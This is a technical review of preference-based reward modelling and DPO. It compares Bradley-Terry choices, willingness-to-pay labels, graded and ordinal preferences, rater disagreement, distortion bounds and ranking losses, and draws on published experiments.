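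The theorem is that no algorithm that receives only such comparisons can always choose the model the developer likes best, however many comparisons it receives. The proof uses two models and two prompts. Model A answers prompt 1 better, and model B answers prompt 2 better. Suppose a hospital values the gain on prompt 1 at 3 and the gain on prompt 2 at 1, while a publisher values them at 1 and 3. The hospital then prefers model A and the publisher prefers model B, but their comparison data are identical because they agree on which answer to each prompt is better. The algorithm must therefore choose the same model for both, so one of them gets the model it likes less.

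This problem arises only when training has to choose between improvements. If the policy could learn the best answer to every prompt, the order of the answers would be enough. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) argues for this reason that a reward model only has to rank answers correctly. That is true if a developer uses the reward model to pick the best of several finished answers to one prompt. But during training, the KL penalty and the policy's limited capacity can force trade-offs between prompts. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a DPO run, and 27% of them ended with a higher loss than at the start, even though the average loss fell. Some of these losses may have risen for reasons other than trade-offs, since the policy did not train on the validation examples.

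The theorem covers only the worst case. It proves that every algorithm fails for some preferences, but not that failures are common.

### Choice frequency as a measure of strength

The proof assumes that every comparison is free of error. When raters disagree about a pair, the Bradley-Terry formula can turn the share $p$ who prefer one answer into a gap of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. For example, a share of 99% implies a gap of 4.6.

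However, the share of raters who choose an answer depends on how easily they can see that it is better, which may have little to do with how much better it is. Whitfill and Slocum point out that nearly everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it, and accurate health information to dangerously wrong advice. The implied gap in quality is then equally large in both cases. If the raters have no medical training, the gap for the health advice can even be the smaller one. If only 60% of them spot the dangerous advice, the implied gap is 0.4, less than a tenth of the gap for a spelling mistake that 99% notice.

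Estimating the share of raters who prefer one answer also takes many labels for the same pair. If 95% of raters would agree on a pair, ten of them will be unanimous 60% of the time. If 99% would agree, ten will be unanimous 90% of the time, so ten labels are often not enough to distinguish the two cases. When a pair has only one label, the reward model's loss on that pair keeps falling as the gap between the two answers' rewards grows, so the best-fitting gap would be infinite if the model were fit to that pair alone.

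Reward modeling nevertheless normally uses one label per pair. Sun and colleagues note that a data set with $N$ answers often has only $N/2$ comparisons, because each answer appears in just one. By contrast, on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models, 130 models had taken part in more than 26,000 comparisons each on average.

### Pooling similar pairs

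A reward model can make up for having only one label per pair by learning from many similar pairs. Suppose 1,000 different pairs each contain one answer with a spelling mistake, and raters prefer the clean answer in 900 of them. A network that treats the mistakes as alike will fit a reward gap of about 2.2, just as if 1,000 people had judged one pair. Sun and colleagues prove that if the true reward depends smoothly on a numerical representation of the prompt and answer, the predicted preference probabilities approach the true ones as the data grow.

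Simulations partly support this defence. In *ResponseRank*, the gaps that ordinary Bradley-Terry models learned from single choices correlated with the true gaps. Models that also received a noisy signal of preference strength did better and needed 61% to 83% as much data to match the ordinary models.

The evidence from real annotators is less favorable to pooling. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two data sets with several judgments per pair. Annotators clearly disagreed on the better answer in 39% of pairs in one set and 24% in the other. Reward models gave these pairs margins similar to those for pairs on which annotators agreed, even when trained on every annotator's label rather than the majority vote. If pooling worked well, the margins for disputed pairs would have been small.

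The models were also overconfident about ties. Skywork, a leading reward model at the time, gave the answer it scored higher an average win probability of 84% when annotators agreed on a winner and 76% when most of them called the pair a tie. Ideally the second figure would be 50%. A smaller model that Zhang and colleagues trained on every label did better on ties, averaging 58%, but averaged only 67% on pairs with a clear winner.

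Better reward models may capture more of the differences in preference strength. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) found that reward models with higher benchmark accuracy tend to predict preference probabilities more accurately. Direct information about strength can also help: when *ResponseRank* used the agreement among four annotators to rank pairs by strength, accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, was 3 percentage points higher than with the Bradley-Terry baseline. But even perfect pooling would recover only how often people choose one answer over another, and that rate can be the same whether the rejected answer contains a spelling mistake or a medical error.

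### Asking what an improvement is worth

To get around the theorem, a developer needs to know how the gaps between answers compare across prompts. Raters could provide this without giving numbers. *ResponseRank* notes that ranking improvements from most to least important can, under reasonable assumptions, determine utilities up to a linear transformation. Sun and colleagues suggest comparing answers to different prompts. If a rater places a correct medical answer above a well-spelled essay, and a dangerous medical answer below the misspelled version, the medical gap must be larger. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) points out that such comparisons assume a single scale of quality for all prompts.

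Whitfill and Slocum asked labelers for the most they would pay to get the better of two answers instead of the worse one. Five dollars is worth five times as much as one dollar, at least for small sums, whereas a rating of 5 need not mean five times the quality of a 1. Five labelers gave more than 25,000 judgments of answers from Chatbot Arena and from Anthropic's preference data. For some pairs, the labelers valued the improvement relative to a reference improvement instead of in money. They reported that stating an amount took about 6% to 10% longer than only choosing the better answer.

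One of the highest values, 6.34, went to a pair of answers to a question about common data structures. One answer listed and explained the structures, and the other was just the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". A pair with two adequate explanations of the term "nuclear family" got 0.13.

To train on these amounts, Whitfill and Slocum replaced DPO's loss with a squared error. If $w$ is the stated value of moving from answer $y$ to answer $y'$, the loss is

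$$\mathcal{L} = (m - w)^2, \qquad m = \beta\,[\log \rho(y') - \log \rho(y)]$$

where $\rho$ is again the factor by which training has changed an answer's probability. At the start of training, when $m$ is 0, DPO gives every pair the same weight, but the slope of the squared error is $-2w$. With the squared error, an improvement worth 100 therefore gets 500 times as strong an initial push as one worth 0.2. It also has a target, since it is smallest when $m$ equals $w$, whereas DPO's loss always falls further if $m$ grows. With unlimited and accurate data, Whitfill and Slocum prove, maximising a reward fitted in this way selects the model the developer likes best.

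The Bradley-Terry model assumes a logistic distribution for the errors in choosing between two given answers, not for the sizes of the gaps across many pairs. The paper is therefore wrong to argue that the stated values contradict the model because they do not follow a logistic distribution. A more informative check used held-out pairs and found that the squared error between the margins and the stated values was 56% lower for the new method than for DPO, although some advantage was likely, since the new method trains on that error.

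### Three experiments with cardinal DPO

Whitfill and Slocum used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so labelers could also say which whole model they preferred. Across 401 cases, the cardinal method chose the preferred model 90.3% of the time and DPO 83.3%. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases, where the cardinal method was right 92% of the time and DPO 33% (the percentages add up to more than 100 because either choice counted as right if the labeler was indifferent). The cardinal method's real advantage may be smaller, because the researchers piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded the one with promising results.

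Another experiment used a reward model in place of people. DPO learned only from which answer the reward model scored higher, while the cardinal method learned from the exact gap between the scores. By the end of training, the cardinal method had raised average reward over the starting model by about 50% more than DPO had. It was further ahead after 2,000 steps than DPO was after 14,000. The two methods did about equally well on pairs with small gaps, and the cardinal method's advantage grew with the gap. These labels had no noise and came from the same reward model that graded the results, so human labels would probably help less. The experiment also does not show that the gaps have to come from people, since standard RLHF already uses the gaps in a reward model's scores.

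The last experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the human judgments. Apart from the last row, the table gives the share of held-out pairs on which each method favored the better answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, judged how important each difference was and whether it concerned substance or style.

| Measure | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
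| Weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The results fit the theory, because the cardinal method did better on pairs with large gaps and DPO did better on style. But across all pairs, both methods were barely better than guessing, and on substance both were worse than guessing. The style sample may have been tiny, since the results match 6 and 5 correct pairs out of 9. On Arena-Hard, the cardinal model won about 55% more often than the DPO model but still won fewer than 6% of its comparisons with GPT-4.

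The results also varied widely with the strength of the KL penalty. With $\beta$ at 0.01 instead of 0.1, the cardinal method favored the better answer in 65% of all pairs and DPO in 50%. With $\beta$ at 0.25, both fell to 34%. Differences of a few percentage points in the main table are therefore weak evidence.

The labels also have weaknesses. The payments were hypothetical, though Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which hypothetical and real payments did not differ greatly. Only one person labeled each training pair, and on a small separate set, labelers agreed with one another about 67% of the time. The experiments give some reason to record how strong preferences are, but they do not show that money measures this better than a graded preference label.

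### When raters disagree

Whitfill and Slocum assume that all judgments reflect one developer's preferences, but comparison data usually come from many people who want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Its developer asks users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students.

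Suppose 80% of users have a high income and lose 1 point of utility if the answer mentions the grant, because they would rather read something else. The other 20% gain 20 points. Mentioning the grant then raises average utility by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points. But if each user picks the answer they prefer, the answer that mentions the grant loses 80% of comparisons, and the policy learns to leave the grant out.

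With more than two answers, the reward model's ranking can differ from a ranking by average utility, even if in every pair the majority prefers the answer with the higher average utility. The table shows an example with three answers and two groups of users.

| Answer | Utility for 60% of users | Utility for 40% of users | Average utility | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 60% |
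| B | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 70% |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 20% |

60% of users prefer A to B, and A's average utility is more than four times B's. But everyone prefers B to C, which raises B's average win rate to 70%. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair scores B about 0.31 higher than A. Without C, A would score 0.41 higher than B. Adding a weak answer that no user likes best therefore changes which of the other two the policy learns to give.

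An answer's average win rate against the others is its Borda count, after a voting rule in which candidates earn points for every rival they beat. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry scores always rank answers by their Borda count if all pairs are equally common and the model can give each answer any score. This follows from setting the derivative of the loss to zero. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of comparisons that $a$ wins against $b$. The best fit then satisfies, for every answer $a$,

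$$\sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b) = \sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big)$$

The left side is the answer's total win rate in the data, and the right side is the total the model predicts. Since a higher score always raises the predicted total, the answer with the highest win rate gets the highest score.

Disagreement does not always cause this problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under a mild extra condition, the ranking matches average utility if people's departures from the average are independent and identically distributed across answers. Ordinary noise can fit this description, but preferences about a grant that matters enormously to a few people do not. The researchers also caution that giving extreme preferences their full weight could be dangerous.

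The same mixing happens when annotators follow different instructions. In Anthropic's preference data, some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models trained on this data, using prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness data scored the harmful answer higher 3.7% of the time, compared with 25.1% for a model trained on both kinds. They then had a model estimate a range of scores for each answer and penalised answers with a wide range. This lowered the rate from 25.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

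### How much average utility can comparisons lose?

Users in the grant example always choose the answer they like more. If they instead choose with Bradley-Terry probabilities, high-income users pick the grant answer 27% of the time and low-income users almost always do. It then wins 41.5% of comparisons, which is closer to half but still a loss. The Bradley-Terry formula flattens out for large gaps, so a gain of 20 points adds barely more wins than a gain of 5.

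Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much this flattening can cost. They define an alignment method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a user prefers $a$ to $b$ with probability $\sigma(\lambda[u(a)-u(b)])$, where a larger $\lambda$ means more consistent choices. If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

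$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\lambda}}{1-e^{-\lambda}}$$

even with infinitely many users. For $\lambda = 5$ this is about 2.5, which means that users may get only 40% of the average utility they could have had.

The proof uses one special answer that is worth more on average than the many ordinary ones. For example, suppose 11.2% of users value the special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the rest value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.05. With $\lambda = 5$, the votes split evenly between any two answers. The special answer has an average utility of 0.112, compared with 0.044 for each of the others, but the votes would be the same if any other answer were the special one.

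RLHF and DPO can do worse than this limit. Without a KL constraint, their worst-case distortion is about $\lambda$ when $\lambda$ is large, which is twice the minimum. Gölz and colleagues proved only that it grows no faster than $\lambda^2$, and *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) later lowered this upper bound to roughly $\lambda$. With a KL constraint, the distortion can grow exponentially if most comparisons involve an answer that the reference policy almost never gives. The reward model then fits those comparisons at the expense of the pairs that matter, and may misrank the answers the policy can actually give.

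Nash learning from human feedback is an alternative that does not use scores. It looks for a policy whose answers win, on average, at least half of comparisons against those of any other policy the KL constraint allows. Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee lower distortion. But its guarantee applies to the average over all users, and *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) notes that it does not extend to subgroups, such as the low-income students.

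### Repeating the question

Developers could learn more about the strength of each user's preferences by asking the same user about the same pair several times. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, propose an estimate that stays finite even when one answer wins every time. If an answer wins $W$ of $d$ comparisons, the estimated gap, in Bradley-Terry units, is

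$$H_W - H_{d-W}, \qquad H_k = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{k}, \qquad H_0 = 0$$

Four wins out of four give an estimate of 2.08, and three out of four give 0.83. With one comparison per user, the estimate is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so its average over users depends only on the win rate. More comparisons per user bring the average closer to the true average gap. In the grant example, the expected estimate favors the grant once each user has made 31 choices.

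Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repetitions needed grows only with the logarithm of $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in average utility that the developer wants to detect. Even so, real data contain far too few repetitions. Chatbot Arena's January 2024 data had 240,000 votes from about 90,000 users, fewer than three votes per user across all their prompts. The method also requires each repeated choice to be independent. A user who remembers their earlier choice will probably repeat it, which would make a weak preference look strong.

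Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a squared-error fit to numerical judgments converges to average utility even when people disagree, so repetition is unnecessary. Willingness to pay would still be a poor measure for the college chatbot, because the students who need the grant most can afford the least. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's amounts by that labeler's standard deviation, which could reduce this bias but also removes real differences in how much people care overall.

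## Do ratings, graded preferences or rankings train better models?

Developers ask annotators for a rating of each answer, a graded preference such as "slightly better" or "much better", or a ranking of several answers more often than they ask what an improvement is worth in dollars. These three formats can all record more than a choice between two answers, but the extra detail affects training only if the loss function uses it.

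### From label to loss

Let $\Delta = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$ be the difference in reward between the preferred answer $y_w$ and the other answer $y_l$, and let $m$ be the grade of the preference: 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". The common ways of training a reward model differ in where the label enters the loss.

| Label | Loss | What the developer sets by hand |
|---|---|---|
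| Rating $s$ of one answer (regression) | $(r(x,y) - s)^2$ | Nothing |
| Plain preference (Bradley-Terry) | $-\log \sigma(\Delta)$ | Nothing |
| Graded preference, as a margin | $-\log \sigma(\Delta - m)$ | A margin for each grade |
| Graded preference, as a weight | $-m \log \sigma(\Delta)$ | A weight for each grade |
| Graded preference, as a soft label | $-p\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$ | A probability $p$ for each grade |

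Meta used the margin version for Llama 2. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the weighted version, called scaled Bradley-Terry. Weighting has the same effect as including a "much better" pair in the data three times.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, brought the margin into DPO. If the two answers have scores $s_w$ and $s_l$, their loss is

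$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)] - \alpha \log(s_w - s_l)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the offset and $\alpha = 0$ gives ordinary DPO. When training begins, DPO pushes every pair apart with a strength of 0.5. With $\alpha = 1$ and a score difference of $d$, the offset changes this to $d/(1+d)$. A difference of one point on a seven-point scale still gives 0.5, and a difference of six points gives 0.86. If the scores come from a classifier and differ by only 0.1, the push drops to 0.09.

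Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that developers choose these margins and weights by intuition. Nothing in the Bradley-Terry model explains why "much better" should count three times as much as "slightly better" rather than twice as much. Their alternative is ordinal regression, which resembles the ordered-probit model that Liddell and Kruschke recommend for ratings. It assumes that an annotator perceives the margin with some random error and picks a grade according to the interval it falls in. With thresholds $0 < \zeta_1 < \zeta_2 < \zeta_3$, the probabilities of the weakest and strongest grades are

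$$P(\text{slightly better}) = \sigma(\zeta_2 - \Delta) - \sigma(\zeta_1 - \Delta), \qquad P(\text{much better}) = 1 - \sigma(\zeta_3 - \Delta)$$

The loss is $-\log$ of the probability of the grade the annotator gave. Training adjusts the thresholds together with the reward model, so nobody has to set them by hand. Training also needs a penalty on large thresholds. Without it, once every margin lies in the right interval, multiplying all rewards and thresholds by the same number above 1 would always lower the loss, so both would keep growing without limit.

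### Two pairs through three losses

Suppose an annotator calls the preferred answer "slightly better" in one pair and "much better" in another. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the margin upward (the negative of the loss's slope) when the reward model gives a margin of 0, 1 or 3. In this example, the ordinal loss has thresholds of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5.

| Loss | Slightly better, margin 0 | Slightly better, margin 1 | Slightly better, margin 3 | Much better, margin 0 | Much better, margin 1 | Much better, margin 3 |
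|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Scaled | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 1.50 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Ordinal | 0.44 | 0.00 | −0.74 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.38 |

For "much better", the ordinal loss is the margin loss with a margin of $\zeta_3$. For "slightly better", only the ordinal loss treats the label as evidence that the reward gap between the answers is small. It stops widening the gap at 1 and reduces a gap of 3, whereas the margin and scaled losses always push the answers further apart.

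This affects the examples of the spelling mistake and the dangerous medical advice from the previous section. Suppose 99% of annotators notice the spelling mistake and call the clean answer slightly better, while 1% call the misspelled answer slightly better. For the medical question, 60% spot the danger and call the safe answer much better, while the other 40% call it slightly worse. A reward model that fits these judgments exactly would produce the following margins.

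| Loss | Spelling mistake | Dangerous advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| Scaled | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Margin | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| Ordinal | 1.0 | 2.1 |

The scaled and margin losses narrow the difference, but they still give the spelling mistake the larger gap because almost everyone agrees about it. The ordinal loss gives the medical error the larger gap, but it can do so only if annotators grade by importance and use the grades the same way for medicine and spelling.

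### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

A fair comparison of ratings and preferences requires both kinds of label for the same answers. No public data set offered this until Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at Nvidia released HelpSteer2-Preference in 2024. Annotators saw a prompt with two answers, rated each answer on five-point scales for helpfulness and other qualities, and then graded how strongly they preferred one to the other. They could not declare a tie, but they could say that neither answer was valid.

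Three to five people judged each pair. The researchers kept the three most similar judgments and averaged them, dropped the 10% of pairs on which even these three differed by more than two grades, and left out the 22% that averaged to zero. Agreement between annotators, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.49 to 0.88, but much of the increase comes from removing conflicting judgments. If three of five annotators call an answer much better and two call it slightly worse, the data set records a unanimous "much better".

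The preference grades closely followed the difference in helpfulness ratings, with a correlation of 0.90. This is a much closer match than in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, where people rated answers separately from the comparison. The HelpSteer2 annotators saw both answers when they rated. Comparing still added detail, because when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases.

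The researchers trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on about 6,800 pairs and tested them on RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. The score is the average accuracy over four categories.

| Training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Regression on five qualities | 92.4% |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0% |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5% |
| Margin Bradley-Terry | 91.5% |
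| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness regression, then plain Bradley-Terry | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness regression, then margin Bradley-Terry | 93.0% |
| Helpfulness regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7% |

The best regression model and the best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch are 0.3 points apart. With this many prompts, chance alone gives each score a standard error of roughly half a point, so neither model is clearly better. Scaled Bradley-Terry's lead over the plain version is more suggestive, at 1.2 points from scratch and 1.0 point when both follow regression training. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in the labels. The margin loss doesn't fit that conclusion well, because it used the same grades as the scaled loss but did no better than the plain version, which ignores them.

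Training on ratings first and graded preferences second gave the best result, perhaps because the ratings set the reward scale and the comparisons separate answers with equal ratings. The combined model also saw more labels than either of the others, so some of its advantage may come from the extra labels.

Nvidia's follow-up, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), kept the seven options, the three to five annotators and the filtering. It collected more than 40,000 judgments and added science, code and 13 languages other than English. The researchers published the pairs that average to zero but did not train reward models on them. Grades also differed between the two companies that supplied annotators. Judgments from one company cluster at "better" in either direction, while those from the other, which handled the multilingual part, cluster around zero. The researchers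 suggest that the companies trained their annotators differently or that the multilingual prompts were easier. If training caused the difference, a fixed margin of 2 for "better" would represent different strengths of preference in different parts of the data.

By then the researchers had stopped using RewardBench. The best models scored above 95%, and the correct solutions to its mathematics problems put the final answer in a box while the wrong ones used a different layout, so a model could choose correctly from the formatting alone. Small gains on RewardBench are therefore weak evidence that any loss function is better.

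### Finer labels and tied pairs

A graded preference can also reduce noise. Suppose 80% of people prefer one answer to another. A binary label from a random annotator is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.16. If annotators can also declare a tie, scored as 0.5, and 60% of the labels are 1 while 40% are ties, the average is still 0.8 but the variance falls to 0.06.

In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) prove that replacing a binary choice with finer, soft labels never increases, and can reduce, a standard measure of how easily a model fits noise. They assume that the average label for a pair equals the share of people who prefer the first answer, whatever scale the annotators use. The proof also covers DPO.

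To make the assumption hold, they suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the answer. The grade then measures agreement rather than importance, so avoiding an obvious spelling mistake deserves the highest grade. In the example above, soft labels of 75% for "slightly better" and 95% for "much better" would give the spelling mistake a margin of 1.1 and the dangerous advice only 0.7.

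The experiments used simulated grades. A large reward model, Skywork 27B, supplied the probability that one answer was better than the other, and the researchers randomly rounded that probability to two, three or five levels in a way that kept its average the same. They then trained two small reward models and averaged five runs of each. In the table, "same source" means held-out pairs from the training data set.

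| Labels | Llama 1B, same source | Llama 1B, RewardBench | Gemma 2B, same source | Gemma 2B, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

On RewardBench, adding a middle level raised the score by about 3.5 points, and going from three levels to five added less than one. The number of levels hardly mattered on pairs from the same source. The simulation gives finer labels two advantages that human grades lack. It makes every grade unbiased but draws the two-level labels by chance, so a pair with a preference probability of 60% got the wrong label 40% of the time. The exact probabilities also let a small model copy a much larger one that topped the RewardBench ranking at the time.

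In a further experiment, *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* kept the number of training pairs at 32,768 but replaced some of them with tied pairs. With 25% ties, accuracy on pairs from the same source rose from 92.2% to 93.4% for Llama and from 93.6% to 94.7% for Gemma. On RewardBench, the change ranged from -1.2 to +0.9 points for Llama and from -0.8 to +1.7 for Gemma, depending on the share of ties. Training on ties alone failed completely, since a reward model can fit them by giving every answer the same score.

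Ties had a much larger effect on confidence. The researchers measured how far each model's predicted probabilities were from Skywork's, using a loss on which always predicting 50% scores 0.69. Without ties, Llama scored 1.04 and Gemma 6.48, so both did worse than a model that knows nothing. With 25% ties they scored 0.33 and 0.60. A tied pair has its lowest loss at a margin of zero, so it counteracts the steady growth of margins under ordinary preferences. (Tie-aware versions of DPO instead give ties a probability of their own.)

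### Learned thresholds and score distributions

Afsharrad and colleagues tested ordinal regression with human grades by training three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, then evaluating each on RewardBench and the harder RM-Bench. The table averages their six results for each benchmark. In the symmetric version, "slightly better" and "slightly worse" have mirrored thresholds. The all-threshold loss adds a penalty for every threshold that the margin is on the wrong side of.

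| Loss | RM-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 62.8% | 75.4% |
| Scaled | 62.0% | 76.8% |
| Soft label | 59.9% | 73.8% |
| Ordinal, symmetric | 63.8% | 78.5% |
| Ordinal, all thresholds separate | 60.1% | 75.1% |
| Ordinal, all-threshold loss | 60.7% | 75.3% |

The symmetric version has the best average and came first in 7 of the 12 comparisons. Its lead over the best hand-set loss is 1.0 point on RM-Bench and 1.7 on RewardBench, which is modest given how much the ranking changes between base models. With Mistral on HelpSteer2, for example, the scaled loss beat the symmetric version by 2.1 points on RewardBench. Learning the thresholds from data does not by itself explain the gain, because the version with separate thresholds did about as well as the margin loss on one benchmark and worse on the other.

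The researchers also tested whether the models could predict the annotators' grades on 448 test pairs. The symmetric model got 29.7% exactly right and 72.5% right to within one grade. For the models trained with the hand-set margin, scaled and soft-label losses, the researchers fitted thresholds after training, and the best results were 16.1% and 48.7%. About 22% of all HelpSteer2 pairs average to a tie and another 33% to a slight preference, so if the test pairs have the same mix, always predicting a tie would score about 22% and 55%. The models with hand-set losses did worse than that, which suggests that their fitted thresholds were poor. The symmetric model did better, though not by much on exact grades.

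When the symmetric model ranked a RewardBench pair wrongly, its average margin was 0.50, compared with 3.83 for plain Bradley-Terry. Smaller margins on wrongly ranked pairs would help in training, because errors with large margins push the policy harder. But the penalty on thresholds also keeps the whole reward scale small, so margins on correctly ranked pairs may have shrunk too. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would undo any change of scale, so the useful comparison is between wrong and right margins within the same model.

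Ordinal levels can also go into the reward model's output. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a language model on ordinary preference pairs to spread its probability over the scores 1 to 9. Training maximises the probability that the preferred answer gets the higher score:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sum_{s=2}^{9} p_w(s) \sum_{t=1}^{s-1} p_l(t)$$

Here $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the score distributions of the preferred and the rejected answer. A tie counts as a failure. The judge that scored C and D in an earlier section gave D a 55% probability of scoring higher than C and a 33.5% probability of tying, so its loss on the pair D≻C would be $-\log 0.55$, or 0.60. It could lower that loss by shifting probability toward higher scores for D or lower scores for C.

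On the same 32-billion-parameter model, this loss did 1.1 to 2.1% better than Bradley-Terry across the benchmarks. The reward is the expected score, and replacing it with the most likely whole number lowered performance by 8.7 to 17.5%, mainly because it produced many ties. The resolution of the output therefore mattered far more here than the choice of loss.

The researchers then added an absolute label of good, normal or bad, which confines an answer's score to the top, middle or bottom three levels. Accuracy rose by 1.1 to 2.1 points on tasks with checkable answers but fell by 0.2 to 2.4 points on RewardBench. They suspect the drop came from errors in the labels, most of which an AI assigned. In a role-playing test with finer manual labels, the Bradley-Terry model scored 66.3%, the margin version 67.9%, the score distribution 68.1% and the score distribution with absolute labels 70.2%.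 Most of the improvement over the margin version in this test therefore came from the absolute labels.

### Do the policies improve too?

Reward-model benchmarks mostly count how often the better answer gets the higher score. They don't measure the size of the margin, which graded labels should improve and the KL-penalised objective uses. The main experiments with simulated grades, learned thresholds and score distributions evaluate only the reward model, so they don't show whether a policy trained with it would write better answers.

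HelpSteer2-Preference also trained policies, using DPO versions of the plain, margin and scaled losses. On AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length, the three policies scored 40.4%, 41.1% and 41.0%, with standard errors of about 1.7 points. On Arena-Hard they scored 52.8%, 52.6% and 52.9%, all below the 55.7% of the model they started from. The grades made no measurable difference to the policies, even though scaling had helped the reward model.

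Reinforcement learning with the best reward model raised the same starting model's scores to 57.6% and 85.0% on the two benchmarks. That run differs from DPO in too many ways to attribute its results to the resolution of the labels. The policy learned from its own new answers, received a continuous score for each, and wrote answers 27% longer than before.

Amini and colleagues found larger gains from their offset when the scores came from a classifier. They trained small models to write positive film reviews or less toxic text, and plotted the classifier's scores against the KL divergence from the reference policy. With 8,000 or 9,000 toxicity pairs, the offset cut toxicity almost in half, while DPO hardly reduced it. With 10,000 pairs, DPO did nearly as well. The offset may therefore mainly reduce the amount of data needed. In the film-review test, the same classifier supplied the offsets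 and scored the results, which is the most favorable setting for the method.

Human ratings gave a weaker result. The researchers trained a 6-billion-parameter offset model on summaries that people had rated on a seven-point scale, then had GPT-4 compare it with the DPO version on 100 prompts. At five levels of randomness in the output, the offset model won 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of comparisons. Each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so only the 62% is clearly different from an even split.

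### Rankings

The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the rater picks the best answer, then the best of those left, and so on. If $s_k$ is the score of the answer in place $k$ of $K$, the likelihood is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{s_j}}$$

In a DPO version, the score is $\beta \log \rho(y)$. With two answers this is ordinary DPO, and with $K$ answers the loss combines $K-1$ choices (*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, 2026). If the four answers about the sky have scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the rater picks D first with 64% probability, then C from the remaining three with 67%, then B from the last two with 73%. The probability of the correct ranking is the product of these, 31%.

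OpenAI used the simpler method for InstructGPT and split each ranking of four to nine answers into all its pairs. Treating the pairs as independent would give the correct order of the sky answers a probability of 29% instead of 31%, because some of the probability would go to contradictory outcomes such as D≻C, C≻B and B≻D, which no ranking can produce.

The pairs also share their errors. If a rater misreads the best of nine answers and puts it last, eight pairs are wrong, and a loss that assumes the pairs are independent treats that one mistake as eight. When the pairs are shuffled into one data set, the reward model also trains on each answer eight times in a single pass, which explains the overfitting that OpenAI saw.

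Plackett-Luce avoids the double counting, but this did not help in the most thorough comparison. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) sampled eight answers per prompt and used a reward model to compare them all. Each answer's label $\psi$ was its average probability of winning. The same small policy was then trained with different losses. The table shows how often another language model preferred the policy's answer to the dataset's reference answer. The margin of error is about one percentage point.

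| Loss | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error on each label | 39.9% | 22.0% |
| Cross-entropy on each label | 49.3% | 25.7% |
| DPO on all pairs | 67.1% | 44.8% |
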